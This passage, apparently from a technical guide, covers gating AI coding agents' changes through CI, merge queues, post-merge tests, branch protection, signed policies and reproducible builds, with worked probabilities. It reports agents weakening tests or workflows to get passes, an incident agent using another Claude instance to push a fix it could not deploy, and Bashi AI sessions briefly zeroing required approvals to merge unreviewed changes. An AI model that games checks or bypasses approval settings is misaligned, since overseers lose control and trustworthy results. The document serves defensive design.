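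This kind of sampling measures how well the gate works but does not block anything outside the sample. If a team merges 1,000 changes a day and 1 percent are harmful, it merges ten harmful changes a day. A person therefore still needs to review every one of the riskiest changes.

It is tempting to skip the sampling and estimate the missed errors from the overlap between two AI reviewers. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m errors are in both lists, the estimated total is

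N ≈ n₁·n₂ / m

For Song's two reviewers, this gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. Together they had found 85, so a team using this method would conclude that about 17 remained. In fact there were 150 errors, and 65 remained. The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, so it underestimates the remaining errors when they tend to miss the same ones.

A more direct test is to run a proposed second reviewer on past mistakes that got through the existing checks. This estimates how often it misses what the first reviewer missed, which matters more than its miss rate on a public benchmark. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if its score improves. Few teams may have the records for such a test, since only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track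 the defects that reach production.

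## Tests and gates before and after a merge

Tests give evidence about a change by running it, so a persuasive description of the code, which might mislead a reviewer, does not affect the result. This matters more as AI models take over other parts of the gate. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), one agent reviews each change, another repairs failing CI checks and merge conflicts, and a third approves what the team's policy allows. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) adds that a change can reach the main branch without a person touching it if the policy is permissive and GitHub's auto-merge is on. If Claude also wrote the change, the required checks may be the only part of the gate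 that does not run on a Claude model, and one of the agents is assigned to get those checks to pass.

### From pull request to rollback

Suppose Ada's coding agent changes how a billing program calculates late fees. The table shows the change moving through a full pipeline, though few small teams have every stage. The main branch is the shared branch the team builds the program from. A release candidate is a built copy that may go to users if it passes further tests.

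| Stage | Who defines the test | Who runs it | What it covers | What a failure blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required checks | The team, often in files the pull request can edit | CI server | The change combined with the main branch as it was when the tests began | The merge |
| Merge queue | Usually the same files | CI server | The change combined with the main branch and every change ahead of it | This change's merge |
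| Merge | No new test | Code platform, which applies the approval rules | The code about to join the main branch | Nothing further |
| Post-merge tests | The owners of each test suite | CI server | The main branch after one merge or a batch of merges | Deployment |
| Release candidate tests | The release team | Deployment system | The built program and its settings | The move to the next environment |
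| Staged deployment | Whoever runs the service, as limits on errors | Monitoring system | The program in use by a small share of customers | The wider release |
| Rollback | No new test | Release engineer or deployment system | An earlier version that worked | Further use of the faulty version |

Each check result applies to only one version of the code, so if the agent adds a line after the required checks pass, the platform has to run them again. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter on Google's methods, recommends carrying the same built program through all later stages without rebuilding it. The program's fixed settings should go with it, because many faults in live services come from configuration.

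Later tests are usually larger and slower. Google generally runs only fast, reliable tests before a merge, because slow or erratic ones hold up engineers' work. The company accepts that some faults will reach the main branch and that it will have to reverse those changes.

### What a test result depends on

The result of a CI run has several inputs:

result = Report(Run(code, tests, workflow, environment))

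The workflow is a file that tells the CI server which tests to run and how. The environment is the machine with its installed software and data, and Report is the script that turns the output into a pass or a fail. The agent is supposed to control the code, since that is what the tests judge. If it can also change something else in the formula, it can get a pass for code that should fail:

- tests: the agent removes a test, loosens it, or writes one that could never fail;
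- workflow: the agent's edit skips a step or ignores its failure;
- environment: the agent alters a software package, a stored file or the test database;
- report: the agent edits the script that reads the output, or posts a result under the name of the required check.

Many of these changes require no special access. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, points out that version control also holds the automation's source code and configuration. An ordinary pull request can therefore change both the code and how the CI server checks it.

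Agents already work on pipelines with the approval of the pipelines' owners. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company Ramp, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recalls that Claude cut the median CI time from about 18 minutes to 6. Better use of the machines or running fewer tests could produce that improvement, and the median time does not show which happened. A team could submit changes with known faults to check whether the faster pipeline still rejects them.

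A passing test can also be worthless when the agent is honest. Suppose the contract imposes a late fee 14 days after the due date, but the agent thinks it means 14 days after the invoice date. If the agent writes both the code and the test from that misreading, the test passes even though the code is wrong. Dykstra mentions that a coding agent may be able to both open pull requests and modify tests. Such an agent can submit incorrect code along with a test that appears to confirm it.

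Even when the agent controls only the code, that code may be able to interfere with the tests or the report if it runs in the same process as the tests. It is safer to run the code in one process and compare its outputs with the expected answers in another process that the code cannot write to.

### Ownership of tests and workflows

The obvious remedy is to make people the code owners of the tests, the workflow files and the scripts that read the results. For tests, this can take a lot of the owner's time, because most changes to a program's behavior require test changes, and the owner has to review them all. A less time-consuming rule lets the agent add tests but requires the owner's approval to edit or delete an existing one. The CI server can run the new code against the tests from both the pull request and the main branch. If a test fails in its old form and passes in its new form, the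 owner should review that edit.

Some tests rarely need editing. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes testing for rules such as "user A can never read user B's data". A new feature seldom justifies weakening such a rule, so the rule's owner can treat almost any edit to the test as suspicious.

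The workflow file should come from the protected main branch, so that an agent's edit to it takes effect only after approval. A policy for automatic approvals should come from there too, because a pull request cannot loosen a policy that the approving agent reads only from that branch. Claude Ship's approval agent becomes active when the repository's default branch, normally the main one, contains a policy file. Copilot's reviewer reads instructions that a pull request can change.

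Even a trusted workflow runs the agent's untrusted code during tests, and that code may be able to read a deployment key if the workflow has one in its environment. The job that runs the code should therefore have no secrets, and a separate job that never executes the agent's code should do whatever requires them.

### Isolated runners and held-out tests

If each CI job gets a fresh runner (the machine that carries out the job), a change cannot leave behind files that affect the next result. Tannenbaum also recommends hermetic tests, which run in a self-contained environment with no outside services. The same code and tests should then give the same result, whoever starts them. A customer or an auditor could repeat such a test on a machine the agent has never touched, which is an advantage over an AI reviewer whose answers vary.

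Isolating tests is expensive and makes them somewhat less realistic. One Google team starts about four hundred servers for every test run before a merge. Other teams replay saved responses from real services, but a test may then pass on an old response even though the live service would now respond differently. The saved responses also need an owner, because an agent that can edit them can change the test's expected results.

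Even if the agent can't edit the tests, it may read them and write code that handles only the cases they contain. The 110 faulty programs in Dong's study had all passed their visible tests. Held-out tests, which the team keeps where the agent can't read them, are harder to satisfy this way. But they become less effective with use, since every reported failure gives the agent some information about them. Repeated attempts also help the agent, as they do with approval requests. If each faulty version has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent versions will pass.

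The gate should therefore report as little as possible about a failed held-out test, limit the number of attempts, and replace the tests from time to time. This also slows honest work, because an agent that learns only that something failed will find the problem hard to fix.

### Deployment credentials outside the agent's reach

Tests protect customers only if every deployment must pass them. An agent that holds a deployment key can skip the whole pipeline, so only the gate should hold that key.

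Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates incidents. It can write documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems. It sometimes writes a fix, but it cannot deploy one. After a model upgrade, the agent used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

In the who-can-act-as-whom graph, this is a missing arrow from the incident agent to the coding agent. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundary must account for its access to other agents, and that it should restrict access and actions instead of relying on a model's instructions. The incident also shows why it helps to keep the deployment key away from every agent. The incident agent had found that the coding agent would take its requests, but this was not enough to get the fix deployed.

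### GitHub's approval to run Copilot's workflows

GitHub treats Copilot's coding agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes a change, no tests or other workflows run in GitHub Actions, the platform's CI service, until a person presses "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions. In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting to skip the approval, but kept approval as the default.

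Pressing the button lets the agent's code run on machines that may hold the company's credentials, but it doesn't approve the merge. The person pressing it should look mainly for changes to workflow files, the scripts they call and the packages they install.

Copilot gets its test results sooner if its workflows run without approval. Skipping the approval is reasonable if the runners hold no secrets and cannot reach internal systems. But if a workflow can deploy the program, the agent's code could run in the same environment as the deployment key before anyone has seen it. The approval rule also depends on GitHub recognising Copilot. If another company's agent pushes through a developer's account, GitHub would normally treat it as the developer and start its workflows without approval.

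### Flaky tests, reruns and hidden failures

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Balancing Safety and Velocity in CI/CD at Slack*, by engineers at Slack, describes a pull request that runs 60 suites of end-to-end tests, which try out the whole program as a user would. If each suite is flaky 1 percent of the time, the chance that none is flaky in a given run is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent, so the other 45 percent of pull requests have at least one flaky suite. The article mistakenly gives this second figure as 55 percent. Slack measured a rate of around 50 percent in 2020.

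Teams often respond by running a failed test again and accepting any pass. Suppose the agent's change charges the late fee twice when two requests arrive at the same moment, and a test detects this 70 percent of the time. One run lets the fault through 30 percent of the time. With up to three runs, the figure is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

An agent allowed to rerun checks without limit will almost certainly get a pass eventually. The gate should limit reruns and keep the failed results along with the passing one.

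Teams also commonly ignore a known failure for a while. The team behind Google Takeout, a service for downloading one's data from more than 90 Google products, could not fix every broken test at once, so it let engineers tag a failing test with a bug report, and the test system then suppressed the failure. As Tannenbaum notes, this is a practical way to keep the remaining results useful. But anyone who can add a tag can turn a fail into a pass, so only the test's owner should have that permission.

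### Merge queues

Two changes can each pass their tests and still break the program together. Ada's agent might change the late-fee function to expect amounts in cents while Ben's agent adds code that calls it with an amount in euros. Both pull requests pass against the old main branch. Tannenbaum calls this a mid-air collision. It rarely affects any given change, but it happens most days at Google.

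A merge queue prevents collisions that the tests can detect. It combines each change with the main branch and the changes ahead of it, has the CI server test the combination, and merges only what passes. Shopify built such a queue when it was merging around 400 changes a day, partly because colliding changes kept breaking its main branch. If the queue tests changes one at a time, every version of the main branch has passed the required tests.

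If tests take T minutes, a queue that handles one change at a time can merge at most 1,440/T changes a day, or 48 for a 30-minute suite. Plaid, a financial technology company with hundreds of changes a day, set a target median wait of five minutes. *Build less, merge faster*, by Plaid engineers Chepanov and Dashevskii (2026), explains that rebuilding everything for each change failed and that the company had to build less.

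Queues can also test changes in batches. A queue that runs one batch at a time through a 30-minute suite would need 625 changes per batch to merge 30,000 a day. If one change in 1,000 fails a test, the chance that a whole batch passes is 0.999⁶²⁵, or about 54 percent. If one in 100 fails, the chance drops to about 0.2 percent, and the queue spends nearly all its time identifying which changes to remove. Running many batches in parallel helps, but the queue then has to predict which of the batches ahead will pass.

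Mitchell Hashimoto, a founder of the software company HashiCorp, has predicted that merge queues will become unworkable if agents multiply the number of changes by a hundred or more. In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou accepts this for queues that handle one change at a time, but argues for making the queue fast and parallel instead of removing it, because it is the only place left where a team decides what its main branch contains. Danjou sells merge queues, but the argument is a good one for anyone building a safeguard, since a team that removes the queue loses a place to stop a change.

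GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports similar pressure on a platform with many customers. Over a year, customers pushed code 50 percent more often but created only 40 percent more CI pipelines, so pipelines per push fell by about 7 percent.

### Testing after the merge at Google and Slack

Google tests each change lightly before the merge and more thoroughly afterwards. The main branch therefore has a true head, which is the latest merged change, and a green head, which is the latest change that has passed the post-merge tests. Most teams build their release candidates from green head. The table compares this approach with a merge queue.

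| | Merge queue | Post-merge gate |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the main branch | Changes that passed, alone or in a batch | Everything that merged, including changes with no result yet |
| What slow tests delay | Every merge | Deployment |
| What happens to a failing change | It stays out | Someone has to fix or reverse it |
| What the deployment system must check | That the code came through the queue | That this exact version passed |

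In 2021, Slack moved most of its testing to after the merge. Less than 1 percent of its end-to-end tests still block a merge. A larger set, under 10 percent, runs on every change after it merges and can block deployment. The rest run on batches of changes and cover less critical features.

When a post-merge suite fails twice in a row, a Slack message alerts an engineer on triage duty, who checks for a flaky test or a broken machine. The problem then goes to the owner of the test suite, next to the developer who made the change, and finally to a deploy commander, who can stop the change from reaching customers. Waiting for a second failure avoids false alarms but leaves a real fault on the main branch longer.

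The 95th-percentile test run time fell from more than 30 minutes to under 18, and Slack found no measurable rise in defects reported by customers. This is good evidence that a post-merge gate can work for ordinary mistakes. But people wrote these changes in 2021, and other people reviewed the code before it merged.

### Exposure at 30,000 merges a day

Anthropic has also turned to post-merge tests, as its merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to the more than 30,000 a day in September mentioned earlier. Anthropic (2026) reports these figures in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, but the September figure is probably closer to a peak than an average. According to Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, the company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

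@IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese news report on the same post, explains that a merge queue that locks the whole repository does not work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts.

While the tests for one change are running, other changes keep merging. If λ is the number of merges a day and T is the length of the tests in minutes, the number that merge before the result arrives is

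λ × T / 1,440

Anthropic does not say how long its post-merge tests take. If they take 30 minutes, then at 30,000 merges a day, 625 further changes are merged before each result arrives. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and for the two CI times that Cherny mentioned.

| Merges a day | 6-minute tests | 18-minute tests | 30-minute tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10 | 31 | 52 |
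| 17,000 | 71 | 213 | 354 |
| 30,000 | 125 | 375 | 625 |

These are averages over a whole day, so the numbers will be higher at busy hours. They count changes that merge on top of an untested one. Most of those changes will be unrelated to it, but some may depend on it, which makes it harder to remove if it turns out to be faulty.

Collisions also increase faster than the number of changes. Graphite, a vendor of code-review tools, works out an example in which any two changes collide 1 percent of the time and each change is exposed to 14 hours of other people's merges. At ten merges a day, the team can expect 0.68 collisions a day. At 40 merges a day it can expect 9.69, which is 14 times as many for four times the work. When collisions are rare, the general formula is approximately

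collisions per day ≈ λ² × (T / 1,440) × p

where p is the chance that two changes collide. In a large repository most pairs are unrelated, so p is far below 1 percent. Even if it is only one in 100,000, a company with 30,000 merges a day and a 30-minute suite can expect about 190 collisions a day.

If one change makes a batch of 625 fail, finding it by repeatedly halving the batch may take ten rounds. At 30 minutes a round, this takes five hours, during which another 6,250 changes merge. Testing many parts of the batch at once is faster but uses more machines. The Takeout team reduced the same problem by running its end-to-end tests every two hours instead of once a night, which left a twelfth as many changes to search.

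A failing main branch doesn't harm customers directly, as long as deployment waits for the tests to pass. But it holds up every good change behind the bad one, so there is pressure to get it passing quickly. At Anthropic, Claude does much of that repair. An agent told to make the main branch pass could fix the code or weaken the test, so repairs need the same protection for tests and workflows as the original changes.

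Mergify, Danjou's company, examined 153,000 merges by 160 teams over 90 days and found that AI-assisted changes broke the main branch about half as often as other changes. This may be because the AI-assisted changes were smaller or were more common in teams with better tests. The measure also misses faulty changes that pass every test.

### What the main branch no longer proves

In a repository with required checks, a change on the main branch has passed those checks. If the important tests run after the merge, a change's presence on the main branch is no longer evidence that it passed them. If the team also postpones approval, its presence shows only that some account was able to merge it. Developers and agents who need approved code then have to start from green head or its equivalent. An agent that starts from the newest version may copy a faulty pattern into other files before the tests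 reject the original.

Code on the main branch may also run inside the company before the verdict, because developers download it, CI machines execute it, and internal tools may include it. According to a passage from Anthropic's post quoted in Second Thoughts, CI alone checks out code about 25 million times a day, not counting developers' machines, agents' sandboxes or research jobs. Running an ordinary bug early is mostly a nuisance and may even help to find it, but a malicious change may steal a credential from one of those machines 20 minutes before a test fails.

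Google's method depends on review before the merge. Takeout's end-to-end tests use test accounts that behave like real ones in some respects, and the team could run them after the merge partly because somebody had already approved the code. Tannenbaum warns that letting unreviewed code communicate with live systems can be dangerous. Google's experience is therefore not evidence that a company can safely move both tests and review to after the merge.

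Anthropic still requires human approval for some of its code, and the team that built the new source control system reviews every change to it. But according to Second Thoughts, those engineers now examine the intent of a change instead of reading every line, so the tests have to catch code that does something other than what its author intended.

Moving approval to after the merge can also undo the earlier remedy of taking workflows from the main branch. That remedy is safe because an agent's edits reach the main branch only after approval. If changes merge before approval, the next post-merge run will use any workflow the agent has edited or test it has weakened. The files that define tests, workflows and deployment therefore still need approval before they merge, even if everything else can wait. They should be a small share of all changes, so a slower gate for them would delay little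 work. @IT reports that Anthropic's new system can control access to individual directories, which is the kind of feature this rule requires.

### Staged deployment and rollback

A change that passes every test may still fail in use. Many companies therefore deploy a new version to a small share of users first, which is called canarying, and stop the rollout if errors rise. They may also put a new feature behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on or off without a new deployment. Honeycomb, a software company, has gone from 30 to 70 pull requests a day. It credits scheduled deployments, feature flags, barriers between components and limited access rights with keeping its outages small, and it reports no spectacular failure caused by AI.

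A canary catches only faults that appear in the small group. Suppose the new late-fee code overcharges one customer in 1,000, and the company tries it on 500 of its 50,000 customers. The chance that the trial includes at least one overcharged customer is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So more often than not, the trial looks fine and the full release overcharges about 50 people. A malicious change may be even harder to catch, because it can stay inactive until a certain date or until it processes a particular customer's data.

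Feature flags need their own gate. If the CI server tests the late-fee feature while its flag is off, a pass doesn't show what happens when someone turns it on. The team should test both settings, and an agent that cannot deploy code should not be able to turn on untested code by changing a flag.

Rollback puts an earlier version back into use. At Google, an engineer can reverse any change to the code with two clicks. Rollback works well for a page that displays the wrong fee, but it cannot recall an email that demanded the fee, recover money from a stranger's account or make a leaked password secret again. If the new version has converted stored records to another format, the old version may be unable to read them.

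A post-merge gate therefore works best for changes whose effects the company can reverse. For the late-fee program, the company could have the new code calculate fees for a week without charging anyone, compare its results with the old code's, and require a person's approval before the first real charge. The program that sends the charges should enforce that approval, because the agent's code could otherwise start charging customers as soon as it runs.

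## Protecting the gate itself: settings, first keys and underlying software

The rule that stops the late-fee program from charging customers is a software setting that somebody has permission to change. An agent with that permission does not need to forge an approval. On 29 September 2026, an agent session at Bashi AI ran a script that set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Manji found the change in the session transcripts.

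An agent could also register its own key in an approver's name, or alter the program that checks signatures. A second gate around the settings would help, but somebody can change that gate's settings too. The chain of gates ends only at people, keys and machines that no agent can reach, so a firm needs to identify them.

### The trusted base of a payment gate

The trusted base is everything that must be sound for the gate's guarantee to hold. The table lists it for the bookkeeping firm's payment gate.

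| Part | What an agent could do if it controlled this part |
|---|---|
| Policy file | Exempt its own payments from approval |
| Protection settings | Switch the gate off for a few seconds |
| Enrolment and recovery | Register its own key as the bookkeeper's |
| Payment credentials | Pay without going through the gate |
| Build machines | Install a different program from the one people reviewed |
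| Bookkeeper's phone | Show one payment and sign another |
| Administrators' accounts | Most of the above |

A small gate is easier to check than a large one. Jing's gate consists of 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file with 17 rules, which one person could read in a few days. But it also depends on an operating system, a Python interpreter and third-party packages, which are all far larger.

### Administration reserved for people

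Four days before the ten-second change, one session at Bashi AI extended the approval rule to administrators. An hour later another session removed it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests as administrators before restoring the rule. From 30 September, under a recorded emergency change, the team's merge script lifted the rule before each merge and restored it right after.

Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 changes entered a protected branch without prior approval. Thirteen received approval afterwards, and four never did. Each of the 17 matches a change to protection settings in the transcripts. Agent sessions made all the settings changes that Manji found, but the transcripts would not show any that a person made on GitHub's website.

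Occasional checks of the settings would probably miss this. A check at a random moment on 29 September had a 1 in 8,640 chance of falling within those ten seconds. The platform's audit log is a better place to look, but Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not let programs retrieve it.

Manji recommends letting agents propose, push and merge changes, but letting only people change the protection settings. Bashi AI could not enforce this because its agents shared the lead's administrator login. Even without agents, an administrator's everyday login is a risk. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a repository's owner cannot log in to a code platform without having the owner's powers. A firm can get around this by giving each administrator a second account, used only for settings and only on a machine where no agent runs.

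An attacker can still steal a person's administrator account. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes how someone used an administrator's leaked password in 2018 to take over the GitHub organisation of Gentoo, a Linux project. The attacker removed the real developers, and malicious code stayed on the main branches for eight to ten hours. Branch protection did not stop the attacker because the stolen account controlled it.

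### A gatekeeper with its own account

Agents often run with administrator rights on their own machine, which lets them change or bypass any gate on it. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), an AI agent writes mathematical proofs and submits them to a shared repository. With the usual administrator rights, the agent could have merged its proofs without going through the checks.

The gate has its own operating-system account, called the gatekeeper, which owns the repository and the signed record of reviews. The agent cannot read or write the repository's files. It can run only eight commands as the gatekeeper: five for tools, such as the one that requests a review, and three for transferring work. The gatekeeper merges a version only if that version has an accepted review and has passed the automatic checks.

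This takes the gate out of the agent's reach without a second machine, but both accounts share one operating system. A flaw that gave the agent administrator rights would expose the repository, the record and the key that signs it. The eight commands also run the gatekeeper's code on input from the agent, so each needs careful review. A gateway on a separate machine, such as the one Kodathala and colleagues built, avoids the shared operating system.

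Before the tests began, Jing also computed digests of the gate's program and policy file and stored them where the agent could not write. Anyone can later recompute the digests to detect tampering with either file. This check works only if someone runs it with a program the agent has not altered, and it does not undo what the agent did in the meantime.

### Changes to the policy under the old policy

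Some policy changes are legitimate, for example when an approver leaves the firm. A good rule is that a new policy takes effect only with the approvals that the current policy requires. If Pₙ is the current policy, then

Pₙ₊₁ is valid ⟹ the approvals for Pₙ₊₁ satisfy Pₙ

Suppose agents cannot supply the approvals that the first policy, P₀, requires, and people never approve a policy that would let agents supply its approvals. Then agents cannot replace P₀ by themselves, so people must have approved its successor, P₁, and the same argument applies to P₂ and every later policy. This does not prove that people understood what they approved. An agent may draft a policy change and describe it misleadingly, so policy changes need a trusted display as much as payments do.

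Guix, a system for installing software, applies a simple version of this rule to its own code. According to *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022), each version of the code contains a file that lists the keys of authorised developers. A new version c counts only if

signer(c) ∈ keys(p) for every parent p of c

where a parent is an earlier version on which c directly builds. An outsider cannot get in by adding a key to the list, because Guix judges that change by the old list. But any one developer on the list can add anyone else, so a single stolen key is enough to take over.

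### First keys and lost phones

The first policy, P₀, has no earlier policy to protect it, and no earlier key can authenticate the first key. ASU's proof assumes closed enrolment, which in practice depends on how the firm delivers the one-time token for the first key. If an administrator emails the token to the bookkeeper and the agent reads that mailbox, the agent can use the token before the bookkeeper does. Handing the token over in person is safer. ASU creates enrolment links with a command-line tool, so anyone who can run that tool can in effect appoint an approver.

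Some systems skip the token and accept whatever key they see first, a practice called trust on first use. This is reasonable if the attacker arrives later, but a poor choice when a coding agent sets up the repository or the gate, because the agent may have chosen the first key. People should compare the first keys with those on the approvers' own devices before the gate goes into use.

The bookkeeper will eventually lose the phone, and the firm will need a way to register a new one. Each recovery method adds a rule to the who-can-act-as-whom graph, and a new rule can extend an agent's reach but never reduce it. A help desk that registers a new phone after an email from the bookkeeper therefore undoes the protection of a careful first enrolment.

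Registering two devices at the start and locking one away is safer. The bookkeeper can then use the spare to approve a replacement for the first. If both are gone, two other people could approve the new key after meeting the bookkeeper in person. A waiting period, with a notice to every existing device, gives the real owner time to object.

### Two keys out of three

Under a k-of-n rule, n people hold keys and any k of them must sign. Suppose Ada and Ben hire a colleague, Cleo, and require two of their three signatures for any change to the gate's policy. An agent that gets one key can no longer change the policy, and the company can still change it if one person loses a key.

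If an attacker takes over each person's devices with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two of the three keys is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.05, this is about 0.7 percent. The table compares it with other arrangements, using the same invented value of p.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can change the policy | Who can lose all their keys without blocking changes |
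|---|---|---|
| One signature, one key each | 14.3% | Any two people |
| Two signatures, one key each | 0.7% | Any one person |
| Three signatures, one key each | 0.01% | Nobody |
| Two signatures, Ada holds two keys and Ben one | 5% | Ben only |

The last arrangement still looks like two-of-three to a program that counts keys. But Ada can change the policy alone, nobody can change it without Ada, and an attacker needs only Ada's devices. This can easily happen by accident, for example if Ada registers a phone and a laptop, or looks after Cleo's key during a holiday. The condition should therefore apply to people:

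number of different people who signed ≥ k

A signature contains no information about how many keys its owner has, so somebody has to keep a list that matches keys to people.

The firm also has to count what its agents can reach together. If one agent can use Ada's key and another can use Ben's, neither has two keys, but the pair does. Let R(P) be everything within reach of all the agents combined. The test is then

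|R(P) ∩ K| < k

where K is the set of keys that the rule counts. The probabilities in the table assume unrelated break-ins, so they are too optimistic if all three people run the same agent on the machines that hold their keys.

There are two ways to build such a rule. The gate can collect separate signatures and count them, or it can use a threshold signature, in which three people hold shares of a single private key. The idea behind the shares is that two points determine a straight line and one does not. Take a secret s = 7, choose a random slope of 5, and compute f(x) = 7 + 5x, keeping only the remainder after division by 13. Ada receives f(1) = 12, Ben f(2) = 4 and Cleo f(3) = 9. Ada and Ben can recover the secret:

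s = 2 × 12 − 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 7

Ada alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through Ada's point could give any of the 13 possible secrets. Real systems use enormous numbers, and the holders combine partial signatures so that nobody assembles the whole key. The result looks like one ordinary signature, so it works with systems that accept only one. But it does not show which two people signed, so a firm that wants to know needs to collect separate signatures. If one machine created the key and split it, that machine once held the whole key, so it is also part of the trusted base.

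### Repository rules signed outside the platform

Platforms do not generally apply k-of-n rules to their own settings. Yelgundhalli and colleagues noted in 2025 that code platforms let any administrator change the protection rules without anyone else's approval. The rules are stored in the platform's database, so a developer who copies the repository does not receive them and cannot check whether the platform followed them.

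Yelgundhalli and colleagues built gittuf to keep the rules, the approvals and a log of changes inside the repository, where anyone who can read it can check them. It works in four steps:

1. The repository's owners sign a list of their own keys and the number of signatures that a new list requires. They also name the people who may write the rules.
2. Those people sign rules such as "two of Alice, Bob and Carol must authorise a change to the main branch".
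3. Suppose Alice approves a change. Alice signs a statement that contains the branch's name, its current version and a digest of the files as they will be after the change.
4. Bob or Carol updates the branch and signs a log entry. Each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so nobody can quietly remove or reorder entries.

Other developers' software can then check each log entry against the policy in force at the time. Because Alice's statement names the current version, nobody can use it later to return the branch to an old state. A single honest developer who runs the check can detect a violation, and can reverse the change if they have permission to push.

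Yelgundhalli and colleagues examined seven past attacks, including the one on Gentoo, and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. This is the designers' own analysis, not an experiment, but the argument is sound for attackers who controlled a server or a web login without having a developer's signing key. If sessions like those at Bashi AI could also use the signing keys, gittuf would not have helped against them.

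gittuf normally detects a bad change instead of blocking it, because the platform still decides whether to accept a push. A deployment system should therefore run the check itself before it builds anything. Developers who do not use gittuf leave no log entries, and its guarantees are complete only if everyone uses it. gittuf's design document adds that any key may change a branch or file that no rule mentions, so a forgotten branch has no protection. When it counts approvals, the software ignores a second signature from the same key, but the document describes no check for two keys that belong to one person.

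The checks take little time for most projects. In tests on the repository of Kubernetes, a large open-source project, checking 1,000 pushes took 22 seconds with one rule for the main branch and 413 seconds with 30 more rules for individual folders. At those rates, checking the 30,000 merges Anthropic makes on its busiest days would take each machine about 11 minutes with the single rule or 3.4 hours with the extra rules. The log may be a worse bottleneck, because it must stay in a single sequence. At 30,000 merges a day, a new entry arrives every three seconds on average, and a developer whose push arrives just after someone else's has to try again.

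gittuf also had a flaw in how it checked policy changes. NVD's *CVE-2026-44544*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, explains that before version 0.14.0 someone who could add log entries could bring back an old policy. Suppose the old policy required one approval and the new one requires two. The owners had properly signed the old policy, so gittuf accepted it again. Mondoo, a security company, reports that the fix gives each policy a number that must always increase. A signature shows that people once approved a policy, but not that it is still the current one, just as a signature on a payment does not show that nobody has used it before.

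### Gate software that agents wrote

Signed rules are useful only if the program that checks them is sound, and an agent may have written part of that program. Clinton reports that Claude writes about 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that an internal version of the Claude Tag agent merges more than half of all code. Clinton does not break these figures down by type of software, so Claude's share of the code for the review tools, build scripts and access controls that control whether its own work may proceed could be similar or much lower.

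Strict human review of those parts is the obvious remedy. But reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, while computers run the machine code that another program, the compiler, produces from it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that these can differ without leaving any trace in the source. Thompson's argument has three steps:

1. Someone changes a compiler so that it recognises the source of the login program and adds a secret password as it translates. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this.
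2. The compiler is itself a program that compiles its own source. A second change makes it recognise that source and insert both changes again.
3. Its author compiles this version once, installs the result and deletes both changes from the source. The source is now clean, but every new compiler built with the installed one still contains both changes.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from programs they did not entirely write themselves. His compiler attack could make a gateway whose source code looks clean accept a signature it should reject. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates the attack using strip, a common tool that removes unneeded data from finished programs, instead of a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) raises the same concern about coding agents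 that write their own successors.

For most firms, an agent is more likely to weaken a gate by adding a subtle bug to the gate's source or changing a package the gate uses, since both are much easier than Thompson's attack. Review and restricted write access should therefore come first. The defences against Thompson's attack are still worth knowing because they also catch simpler tampering on build machines.

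### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same program, down to the last bit. Several people can then build the gateway on separate machines and compare digests:

SHA-256(program from machine 1) = SHA-256(program from machine 2)

If the digests match the installed program's digest, the program was built from the published source and tools, unless someone tampered with all the build machines in the same way. An agent that controls only the company's build machine cannot substitute another program without being detected.

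Small details, such as a date that the compiler writes into the program, often keep a rebuilt program from matching the original. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) points out that outsiders also need enough information about the original tools and settings to repeat the build, and published software may not include that information. According to *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025), much important software is already reproducible, but very few independent verifiers exist to rebuild it.

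A match does not show that the source is harmless. It also does not rule out Thompson's attack, because people who all use the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted program.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, tests the compiler itself with the help of an unrelated one. Let A be the compiler in use, S its source, and T the unrelated compiler. The test has two steps:

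B₁ = T(S)

B₂ = B₁(S)

The tester first uses T to compile S, which gives B₁. B₁ should do what S specifies, although it will not be identical to A because T produces different machine code. The tester then uses B₁ to compile S again, which gives B₂. If A was originally built by having the compiler compile its own source, B₂ should match A bit for bit unless A contains changes that are not in S, in which case they will differ.

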